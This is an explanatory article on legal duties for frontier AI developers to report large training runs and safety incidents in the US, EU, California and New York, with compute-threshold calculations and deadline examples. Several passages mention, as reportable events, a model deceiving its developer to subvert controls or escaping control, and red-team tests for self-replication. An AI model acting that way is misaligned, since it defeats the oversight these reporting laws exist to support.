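# Mandatory notification duties for frontier AI developers: training runs and safety incidents

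## What a notification duty consists of

A notification duty is a legal obligation to tell a public authority that a specified event is planned or has happened, but it does not require waiting for permission. Since 2023, several governments have placed such duties on frontier AI developers, the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some duties require a developer to report that it is training, or is about to train, a model above a certain size. Others require it to report incidents, such as the theft of a model or a model's escape from the developer's control.

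The United States required developers to report training runs under an executive order issued in October 2023, which it has since rescinded. The European Union's duties began to apply in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### Why governments want notice

The case for these laws starts from the fact that officials mostly know only what a developer has announced, while the developer knows what it is training, how many chips it is using, how the model did in recent tests and what went wrong. Until recently, governments learned of a new cutting-edge model only after it was publicly announced, unless the company chose to tell them earlier (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

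The imbalance is widest for models that a company uses only internally. As Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, these models leave none of the traces that a released product does when users complain about it and outside researchers, journalists and competitors study it. Companies also often run them with fewer safeguards. A regulator needs information to know which questions to ask, but can often get that information only by asking them. Kwon and Casper give the example of a bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would let officials demand a company's code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but officials would first have to know which company to investigate. A duty to notify avoids this problem by requiring the developer to provide information first.

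California's legislators reasoned similarly when they passed SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, in 2025. In the act's opening findings, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. But they found that not every developer reported consistently or fully enough, and that the state needed to learn of incidents promptly to respond to them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor had requested, adds that even a perfect safety policy will not prevent every bad outcome, so authorities need a way to learn from the ones that occur, and may then find that an existing agency already has the power to act.

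### Notification, licensing and disclosure

A notification duty requires a developer to send a report but, unlike a licensing regime, lets it proceed without an official's approval. Belfield sketches how notification could develop into licensing. Companies would first give advance notice of a large training run, later submit a risk assessment with it, and eventually need a regulator's approval, as they do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. Belfield thinks even the risk assessment would add little burden, since companies already plan these runs at length.

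None of the American or European duties requires approval, and there is a decent argument for not requiring it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that a crude measure of risk should trigger only light, provisional requirements, and that more burdensome and definitive ones should wait for better evidence. The size of a training run is a crude measure, and an official has little else to go on before training starts. It can justify requiring notification, but it is weak grounds for forbidding the run.

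Public disclosure has a different audience from notification, and SB 53 requires both. Large developers must publish a safety framework on their websites, and every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Incident reports go to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, Cal OES will produce an annual report containing only anonymized and aggregated information. Confidentiality makes it easier for a company to be frank about a failure, but harder for anyone outside government to notice that a report is missing.

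Voluntary reporting is the least demanding arrangement, and a company can drop it as soon as it becomes awkward. SB 53 gives it a minor role by encouraging, but not requiring, developers to report incidents involving models below the act's size threshold.

### The five parts of a duty

A notification duty has five parts: whom it covers, what triggers it, when the reporting period starts and how long it lasts, what the report must contain, and what happens to a developer that does not report.

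Coverage usually depends on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue. The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25. California keeps no register of the companies that meet its definition, as Kwon and Casper note, so in practice each developer has to determine for itself whether it is covered.

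The trigger for a notification duty can be a number or an event. Numbers leave less room for argument, because someone has to judge whether an event fits the law's description. For example, one of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in SB 53 is a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Catastrophic here means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The people best placed to judge whether such an incident has happened work for the company that would have to report it.

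When the clock starts can matter more than how many days it allows. California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. According to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the 72 hours start either when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. Suppose a model deceives its developer in a reportable way on March 1, an engineer sees suspicious logs on March 10, and an internal review confirms the cause on March 20. If the logs are enough for a reasonable belief, New York's deadline is March 13, a week before the review ends. If the clock started only when the company reached its own conclusion, the deadline would be March 23, or later if the review took longer.

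The required content ranges from a few lines to the findings of a full investigation. A report to Cal OES needs the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for complying with the EU's AI Act, must report much more. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, list a root-cause analysis, the chain of events and the corrective measures, with interim reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A drawback of longer lists is that developers could treat them as the most they need to report rather than the minimum. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which proposes what companies should report about models in internal use, acknowledges this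 risk for any such standard.

A penalty may not apply to every developer with a duty to notify. SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the clause that Kodama and Chen quote applies to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents but do not face that penalty. The EU can impose fines, and if the European Commission learns of a large model that its developer did not report, it may also classify the model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative.

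All of this depends on someone noticing when a developer fails to report. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre (Heim and Koessler's paper has the same main title), Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest several ways to find an undeclared training run. Cloud companies could identify their largest customers, regulators could keep a database of big computing clusters, and the law could protect employees who speak up. They doubt that thorough checking is feasible without new legal powers or international agreements. For now, compliance depends heavily on developers' honesty and their fear of exposure.

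### Before harm and after an event

A developer can notify the authority of a training run before the model exists. *Recital 112* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the preamble to the EU's AI Act, says that early notice lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, anticipate a model's arrival on the market and start talking to its developer. It adds that this is especially important for models that a developer plans to release as open source, because safety measures may be harder to apply after release.

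Erben and colleagues observe that a notice at this stage may be of limited use for assessing risk, because the model has not yet been trained. They recommend a second, fuller submission when training is complete and a third when the model is final. From the first notice alone, officials learn who is building a large model and when to examine it.

Incident reports provide evidence of what a model or its developer did. They come later than notices of training runs, but they can still arrive before anyone is harmed. Under SB 53, a deception incident is reportable even if no one is injured. When a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, who may still be able to prevent the harm.

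In the EU, a developer must report crossing the compute threshold. In California, compute only determines who is a frontier developer, and SB 53 does not require developers to announce a training run. Its closest equivalent is a requirement that large frontier developers send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify.

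### Training compute

Training a model means running large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this process takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler illustrate the difference between this total and a chip's speed with Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second and would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at that rate.

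For many language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments into which developers divide text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how the parameter should change takes about four more.

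Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 3.6 times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one. A developer planning to put this model on the European market would have to notify the Commission, but the model would not make it a frontier developer in California. The run would occupy about 190,000 A100 chips for a week if they ran at full speed, which chips do not reach in practice. It would cost about $25 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $7 million in computing costs per 10^25 operations.

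The formula assumes that every parameter is used for every token. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, N has to be the number of active parameters. The formula also leaves out later refinement of the model, which the laws count. SB 53 includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications in the total. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1% of the main run's compute in most cases. A year later, Erben and colleagues reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had devoted about 20% of the compute for its R1 model to training after the main run. A similar share would raise the example to 4.5 × 10^25, still between the two thresholds.

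Lawmakers chose training compute largely because a developer can estimate it in advance, a reason Recital 112 gives explicitly. The developer decides the number of parameters (N) and the amount of training data (D), and has to reserve the chips before training starts. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must therefore notify within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers typically know that a model will meet the threshold one to three weeks before the main training run begins. On that estimate, the last day for notice falls between a week before the run starts and a week after.

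A model's abilities would be a better guide to its dangers than compute, but Belfield notes that people often discover those abilities only after training or even after release. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is also hard to game, because a developer who cuts compute without improving its methods generally gets a weaker model, and that a compute threshold spares small firms, because only rich ones can afford runs large enough to cross it. They recommend compute as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, while accepting that more efficient training methods weaken its link with capability. California's legislators also valued early certainty. They required the state's Department of Technology, in its annual review of the act's definitions, to consider how far developers can tell before training begins whether the law will apply to them.

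Illinois, South Korea and China have reporting duties as well. Those of the US government, the EU, California and New York compare as follows.

| Law | Status | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Rescinded | Ongoing or planned development of a model above 10^26 operations | Reports on an ongoing basis |
| EU AI Act, notice of large models | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Model meets, or will meet, the 10^25 FLOP threshold | Without delay, two weeks at most |
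| EU AI Act, incident reports under the Code of Practice | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief |

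## The US order of 2023 to report planned training runs

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, was the most ambitious attempt so far to make developers tell a government about large training runs before starting them. According to Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023), the order wrote into federal policy the voluntary commitments that seven companies, including Google, Anthropic and Meta, had made to the White House three months earlier. It lasted less than 15 months. President Donald Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term, before the Commerce Department had finished the rules needed to implement it fully.

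### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or "demonstrating an intent to develop", a potential dual-use foundation model. The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is very good, or could easily be modified to be very good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The definition included models with safeguards against such uses.

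These companies had to report any ongoing or planned training and how they were protecting it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and who possessed the model weights, how they protected those weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers look for a system's flaws and dangerous abilities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until it had done so, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

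*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that the order never required companies to run specific evaluations or to report that a particular capability had emerged. A company that did very little testing would therefore have had few test results to report.

### The thresholds

The order used compute as a stand-in for these abilities until Commerce set its own technical conditions. The threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The drafting was a little careless, because these interim thresholds applied to a model that "was trained" with that much compute, although the duty also covered planned training.

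Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The order set the threshold at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, for machines in a single data center connected by links faster than 100 gigabits per second. About 320,000 Nvidia A100 chips would reach this threshold. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days. At 40% of full speed, which is closer to what developers achieve, it would take about 29 days.

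The cluster threshold therefore covered facilities that could complete a reportable training run within weeks. Belfield says the reporting of data centers and large foreign cloud jobs was meant to prevent an undetected run. If officials know where the large clusters are, they can ask the owners what is running on them, even if no developer has reported a run.

### The quarterly reports that Commerce proposed

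The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, published a proposed reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, 2024. It would have covered American companies, including their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. They would have had to report if they conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations, planned to do so within six months, or acquired a large computing cluster. BIS proposed raising the network speed in the cluster definition to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the condition that the machines be in a single data center. It left biological models to a separate survey.

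A company would have emailed BIS a list of its reportable activities in the quarter just ended and those planned for the next six months. The email would have been due every year on January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15. BIS would then have sent questions covering at least the subjects in the order, and the company would have had 30 calendar days to answer. It would have had 14 days to resubmit incomplete answers. It would have had seven days to clarify anything BIS asked about, though it could have requested more time to do so.

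Suppose the rule had been in force in 2025, and a developer had decided in March to start a run of 3 × 10^26 operations on September 1. The calendar, with some assumptions about how fast BIS works, might have looked like this.

| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| April 15 | The developer emails BIS. The notice covers plans up to October 15, so it includes the September run |
| April 25 | BIS sends its questions |
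| May 25 | Answers are due, after 30 days |
| June 2 | BIS tells the developer that its answers on security are incomplete |
| June 16 | Revised answers are due, after 14 days |
| June 20 | BIS asks for a clarification |
| June 27 | The reply is due, after seven days |
| September 1 | Training starts, without any need for approval |

In this example, BIS has a full set of answers two months before training starts. But if the developer had decided on the run on April 20 and started it on June 1, its first notice would not have been due until July 15, six weeks into training. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers typically know a model will meet the EU threshold only one to three weeks before the main run, so notice after the start of training could have been common. With reporting dates about 13 weeks apart, one would fall within a gap of one to three weeks less than a quarter of the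 time. However, developers reserve chips and set budgets well before then, so a lot would have depended on how firm an intention had to be before BIS treated it as a plan, a word the proposed rule did not define.

The rule also did not specify whether to add together successive stages of training. It applied to a "training run" above the threshold and defined training to include fine-tuning. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for the main run and 4 × 10^25 for later reinforcement learning, California's law would count the full 1.2 × 10^26. Under the BIS rule, the developer could have argued that neither run exceeded the threshold.

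Under the proposal, a company that had reported once would have had to keep writing to BIS for seven more quarters, even if only to affirm that it had nothing to report. If the run in the example ended in December 2025 and the developer planned nothing else, these affirmations would have continued from April 2026 until October 2027. This would have made it easier for BIS to notice a missing report, but only from a company that had reported before.

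BIS expected the burden to be small. It estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all with ample resources, and that new respondents would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the reports. That is about 330 hours each if there were 15 respondents.

Commenters disagreed about whether the proposed rule required the right things. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to its reliance on compute thresholds. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wanted the rule to go further. In *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, it asked that companies report unforeseen behavior by their models within a week of discovering it. This would have filled a gap, since neither the order nor the proposed rule had a separate deadline for incidents. A developer that discovered something alarming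 on April 16 would not have had another scheduled notice for three months.

### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

When a developer rents chips, the cloud company also knows something about the training run. The order therefore told Commerce to propose a second rule requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their computers to train large models. Commerce published this proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on January 29, 2024, more than seven months before the rule for developers.

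A transaction with a foreign person triggered the duty if it resulted, or could result, in the training of a large model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. According to the text archived in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), these capabilities included finding vulnerabilities, tricking people into giving up access, and generating disinformation. Commerce was to set the exact technical conditions. Until it did, the order's default was again 10^26 operations, on a cluster of the size described above.

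A provider would have had to report within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of learning about it. A signed agreement to train such a model would have triggered the duty, so if a foreign company signed on March 1, the report would have been due by March 16, possibly before any training began. A contract could also become reportable partway through. In one of the proposal's examples, a customer's training job starts out too small to count, but changes during training give the provider reason to believe that the model will meet the conditions. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to report to the provider, which would have passed the information on. If a reseller repeatedly failed to comply, the provider would have had to stop supplying it.

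Under the proposal, each report would have had to identify the customer and its ultimate owner, with payment details and internet addresses. It would also have had to estimate the number of operations, give the expected start and end dates, name the type of AI chip, and describe how the customer secured its model weights, including any thefts in the previous four years. The provider would have had to certify that the report was true and complete. A cloud company has good records of chips and payments, but it would not normally know about a customer's past security breaches. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, supported the aim of stopping malicious foreign use, but its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) argued that several deficiencies would make the proposal ineffective.

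Reports from cloud companies would have given the government a useful source other than the developer, but only for foreign customers. If an American developer rented chips from an American cloud company, the government would have had to rely on the developer to report the run.

### The argument over the Defense Production Act

The order based its duties on developers mainly on the Defense Production Act, which Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) describes as a Korean War-era law for speeding up and expanding supply. Section 705 of the Act allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer it, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. BIS already used this power to survey industries, but adding ongoing, periodic reports to the survey regulations was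 new, as Skadden's *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024) explains.

Under Section 705, willfully failing to report is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, though the prospect of prison might deter executives. The cloud proposal rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Under that law, a civil fine could reach $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and a willful violation could bring up to 20 years in prison. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of computing costs, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million. A cloud company that failed to report a foreign customer's run of that size could therefore have been fined about $140 million, compared with at most $10,000 for an American developer that willfully failed to report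 its own.

Opponents of the order argued that Congress had passed the Defense Production Act to get essential goods made and delivered, and that a president should not use it to supervise a new technology. This argument has some merit, because the order applied to companies whether or not they sold anything to the military, and tests of whether a model can copy itself are very different from what industrial surveys usually cover.

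BIS argued in the proposed rule that manufacturers of aircraft, tanks, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models to compete with foreign rivals. The government therefore needed to know who was building such models and whether it should do more to encourage their development. BIS said the government needed safety results because an unreliable model in military equipment could kill people, and security details because it could not depend on a model that an enemy might disable or manipulate. It also needed to know about dangerous capabilities so that the defense industry could prepare for adversaries who might use them. Presidents had interpreted the Act broadly before. Roll Call notes that Trump used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to control exports of medical goods.

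This argument is a reasonable basis for asking how many companies are building large models and how well they protect them, especially as section 705 gives the president a lot of discretion. It is less convincing as a basis for permanent reporting, because similar reasoning would apply to almost any technology the military might buy. No court ruled on the question while the order was in force.

### What the government received

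On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that agencies had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report. That September, BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called the January exercise a "pilot survey".

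The best evidence that companies reported is a statement from the Department of Commerce, which received the reports. On the order's first anniversary, the department wrote that developers of the most powerful systems "have notified" it of their red-team results and their plans to train powerful models. It did not name the companies or describe what they had submitted, and the Defense Production Act prohibits publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defense. BIS wrote in September 2024 that the 10^26 threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use", so any runs of that size that companies reported were probably planned or still in progress.

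*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that the order showed compute-based reporting to be administratively workable and reporting by cloud providers to be operationally feasible. The survey gives only modest support to the first conclusion, because having a small number of companies answer a questionnaire is an easy test. The second conclusion is too strong, because the rule for cloud providers never took effect. Ansari also notes that the system relied on companies' own compute figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

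In December 2024, Covington predicted that the incoming Trump administration would probably halt work on the reporting rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148 (Counsel Stack, note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). Three days later, he signed another order telling officials to immediately review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). The quarterly reports never began. The rule was still unfinished in November 2024 (AGORA, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024), and Commerce did not complete it before Trump revoked the order.

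The cloud proposal also rested on an order Trump issued in January 2021, *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, which called for action against foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. That order could still support the proposal's requirement that providers verify their foreign customers' identities. The duty to report training runs came only from Biden's order. AGORA still listed the whole proposal as unenacted in March 2025. Congress had never voted on either reporting duty, so Trump did not need its consent to end them.

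## The European Union's two-week notice for large models

The European Union's reporting duty is set by legislation, so removing it would take a new law rather than a presidential order. Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act bind any company that puts a large enough general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies based outside the EU.

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model counts as a model with systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training takes more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can adjust this threshold without new legislation, and people disagree about whether it is still at the right level.

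The presumption applies only to general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) usually count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only play chess or forecast the weather does not qualify, however much compute its training used.

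### When the two weeks start

Under Article 52, the provider (the company that markets the model under its own name) must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks". The two weeks start when the model meets the requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met".

The words "will be met" can move the deadline to before training ends, or even before it begins. Without them, the two-week period would start only when the running total of operations passed 10^25, partway through training. The European Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the main pre-training run, the long first stage that gives a model its general abilities, and to notify the Commission if the estimate is above the threshold.

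The guidelines also adopt a fairly low standard of knowledge. Notice may be due once a provider can reasonably foresee that its model is "reasonably likely" to meet the requirement. This arguably stretches the Act, since knowing that something will happen is more than thinking it likely. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that waits for certainty takes a risk.

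### A dated example

The model from the first section has 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, and training it takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations. A developer might train it on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The Commission's guidelines list an H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second and, in their sample calculations, assume that chips achieve half their peak. At that rate, the cluster would perform about 7.9 × 10^18 operations per second and finish in about 53 days.

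| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 12 | Researchers compare several designs, including this one |
| February 2 | Management chooses this design and reserves the chips, so the company knows that the model will exceed 10^25 |
| February 16 | Last day for notice |
| March 2 | Pre-training starts |
| March 16 | The running total passes 10^25 |
| March 30 | Last day for notice if only the actual crossing counted |
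| April 23 | Pre-training ends |

In this example, the words "will be met" mean that the Commission learns about the model six weeks earlier, two weeks before training starts instead of more than halfway through.

The date of knowledge is open to argument. An official could contend that the company already foresaw the run on January 12, which would make the notice due on January 26. February 2 seems the better answer, because until then the company might have chosen a smaller design. A developer might also try to delay its estimate until March 1, the day before training, and notify on March 15. That would be hard to defend, because a company that has reserved 16,000 chips for nearly eight weeks must already have a good idea of the total, and "without delay" means that two weeks is the maximum.

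If the company decides on April 6 to train on 18 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, the total rises to 4.3 × 10^25. Article 52 does not require a second notice, because the company has already reported that the model will exceed the threshold. The Commission might not learn the new figure unless it asks for the model's technical documentation.

An increase matters much more when the original plan was below the threshold. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10^24 operations, so its developer would not have to give notice at first. If the developer raised the planned data to 18 trillion tokens on April 6, the expected total would become 1.08 × 10^25 and notice would be due by April 20, even if the running total was still well below 10^25. The European Commission therefore wants developers with estimates under the threshold to keep monitoring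 their actual and expected compute.

This monitoring should continue after release, because the Commission treats everything a developer builds on one pre-training run as the same model. A developer that released the 9 × 10^24 model in June and used another 1.5 × 10^24 operations to improve it in November would have to notify. It could object that Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, refers to work done "prior to deployment" when describing which compute counts. The Commission's reading makes more sense as policy, since otherwise a developer could stay under the threshold by releasing a model early and finishing it later.

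### Which operations count

Developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data (training data generated by another model), unless that data is publicly accessible. In the European Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100.

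Generating synthetic training data can add a lot of compute. Suppose a developer uses a 400-billion-parameter model to generate 10 trillion tokens and keeps the best trillion. Generation takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so producing the data takes about 8 × 10^24 operations, four-fifths of the EU threshold. Training a model of the same size on the trillion tokens kept would take only 2.4 × 10^24 operations.

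Developers can leave out tests of the finished model, failed experiments, and the training of separate models that score its answers during training. They can also leave out the compute used to train a "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one. A company could therefore use 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train a large model, then use it to teach a small one that stays under the threshold, although it would still have to count the compute for generating any non-public teaching data. The Commission exempts the compute for generating public data because such data may be indistinguishable from other public material. Read literally, however, this exception would let a developer subtract the 8 × 10^24 operations in the example from its total by publishing the data.

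For estimating the total in advance, the guidelines offer two methods. One is the formula from the first section, six times parameters times tokens. The other starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is the share of that speed it achieves. A developer may use another method if it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. For a reported figure of 3.6 × 10^25, the true total could be from about 2.5 to 4.7 × 10^25, and the duty applies either way. But a developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 could end up using 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, so it has to keep checking as training proceeds.

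The notice can be very short. Providers must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and describe how they arrived at it. For the model in the example, "3.6 × 10^25 FLOP" and a few lines of arithmetic would probably be enough. Providers send the notice through EU SEND, the European Commission's secure document platform. The guidelines do not require them to report the dates of the run, the location of the chips or the security of the model weights, which the US order and the rules proposed under it would have covered. As Ansari notes, officials have to rely on the company's own compute figure, as they did under the US order.

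### Models that a company keeps to itself

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and the Act defines a provider as a company that puts a model on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that these definitions together may leave unreleased models outside the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

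This argument goes too far if it exempts every unreleased model from the notice. Training is normally over by the time a model goes on sale, so the words "will be met" would have almost no effect if the duty began only then. The Commission expected developers that were already training or planning such models in August 2025, "with a view to placing the model on the market", to notify it within two weeks.

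The argument is much stronger for a model that its developer never means to sell. The European Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market at least when the use is essential to a product or service for others in the EU, or when it affects the rights of people there. A model used internally to handle customers' requests would qualify. A model that only helps a company's researchers design its next model might not, and the Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. A company could plausibly train a very capable model for its own research and conclude that it does not have to notify the Commission.

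### Companies that modify another company's model

The European Commission regards a company that fine-tunes another developer's model as the provider of the modified model only if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 1.2 × 10^25. A company that exceeds it must itself notify the Commission and take on the duties for models with systemic risk.

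Outsiders often do not know how much compute went into a model. If the modifying company cannot find out or estimate the figure, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In the example, a company without the original figure would face a threshold almost three-quarters lower. The Commission wrote in 2025 that few modifications might meet the test, and that it was mainly meant for the future.

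The test leaves a gap just below the threshold. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and another modifies it using 2 × 10^24 more. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the threshold, but the second company has used less than a third of the original compute and the first has not changed anything. On the one-third test alone, neither would have to notify the Commission. The Commission could still conclude that the modification was significant, or designate the model itself, but it would first have to find out about the model.

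### Contesting the presumption

A provider can argue in its notice that, in exceptional cases, its model poses no systemic risk even though its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question. It can submit actual or forecast benchmark scores, and the European Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so the arguments are more likely to succeed for a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than for one at 3.6 × 10^25.

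A provider cannot avoid classification by citing safeguards, such as a promise to block dangerous requests, because in the Commission's view the model still poses a risk that the provider has to manage.

A better argument is that the model is no longer near the frontier. High-impact capabilities are measured against the most advanced models at the time of the notice, and the Commission accepts that this level will rise. If it rises while the threshold stays at 10^25, more developers will have to notify the Commission about models that are fairly ordinary for their time, and more of them will have a good case for an exemption.

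A developer that notifies before training has a harder case to prove because it has no model to test and can offer only forecasts. The European Commission has said it may consider later evidence. Article 52 does not set a deadline for the Commission's decision, and the provider's duties continue in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. If the Commission plans to reject them, the provider can first respond to a draft decision. A provider whose arguments are accepted must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

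### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also classify a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must apply the criteria in Annex XIII, and it says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. This lets the Commission classify a model that performs as well as the leading models but uses much less compute.

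A company designated in this way takes on the extra duties when it learns of the decision. After six months it can ask for a reassessment, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the request fails, it has to wait another six months before asking again.

If the Commission designates a model because its provider failed to notify, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider may also face a fine. Failing to notify therefore does not postpone the duties in law, although in practice it does until the Commission finds out.

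### Notices so far and the 2026 amendments

The European Commission's published answers about these duties do not give the number of notices it has received. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* reports only that the AI Office has received information from providers since 2025 and discussed compliance with them. Elsewhere the Commission calls the notice one of the Act's straightforward duties and expects providers to send it "without any further delay". That wording suggests that some notices were late, though it could be just a reminder.

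Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission's page on the article links to its guidelines but not to any list. With a list of names, a rival, journalist or employee who knew of a large model could see if it was missing, though the list would not reveal how much compute each model used or what its provider had reported.

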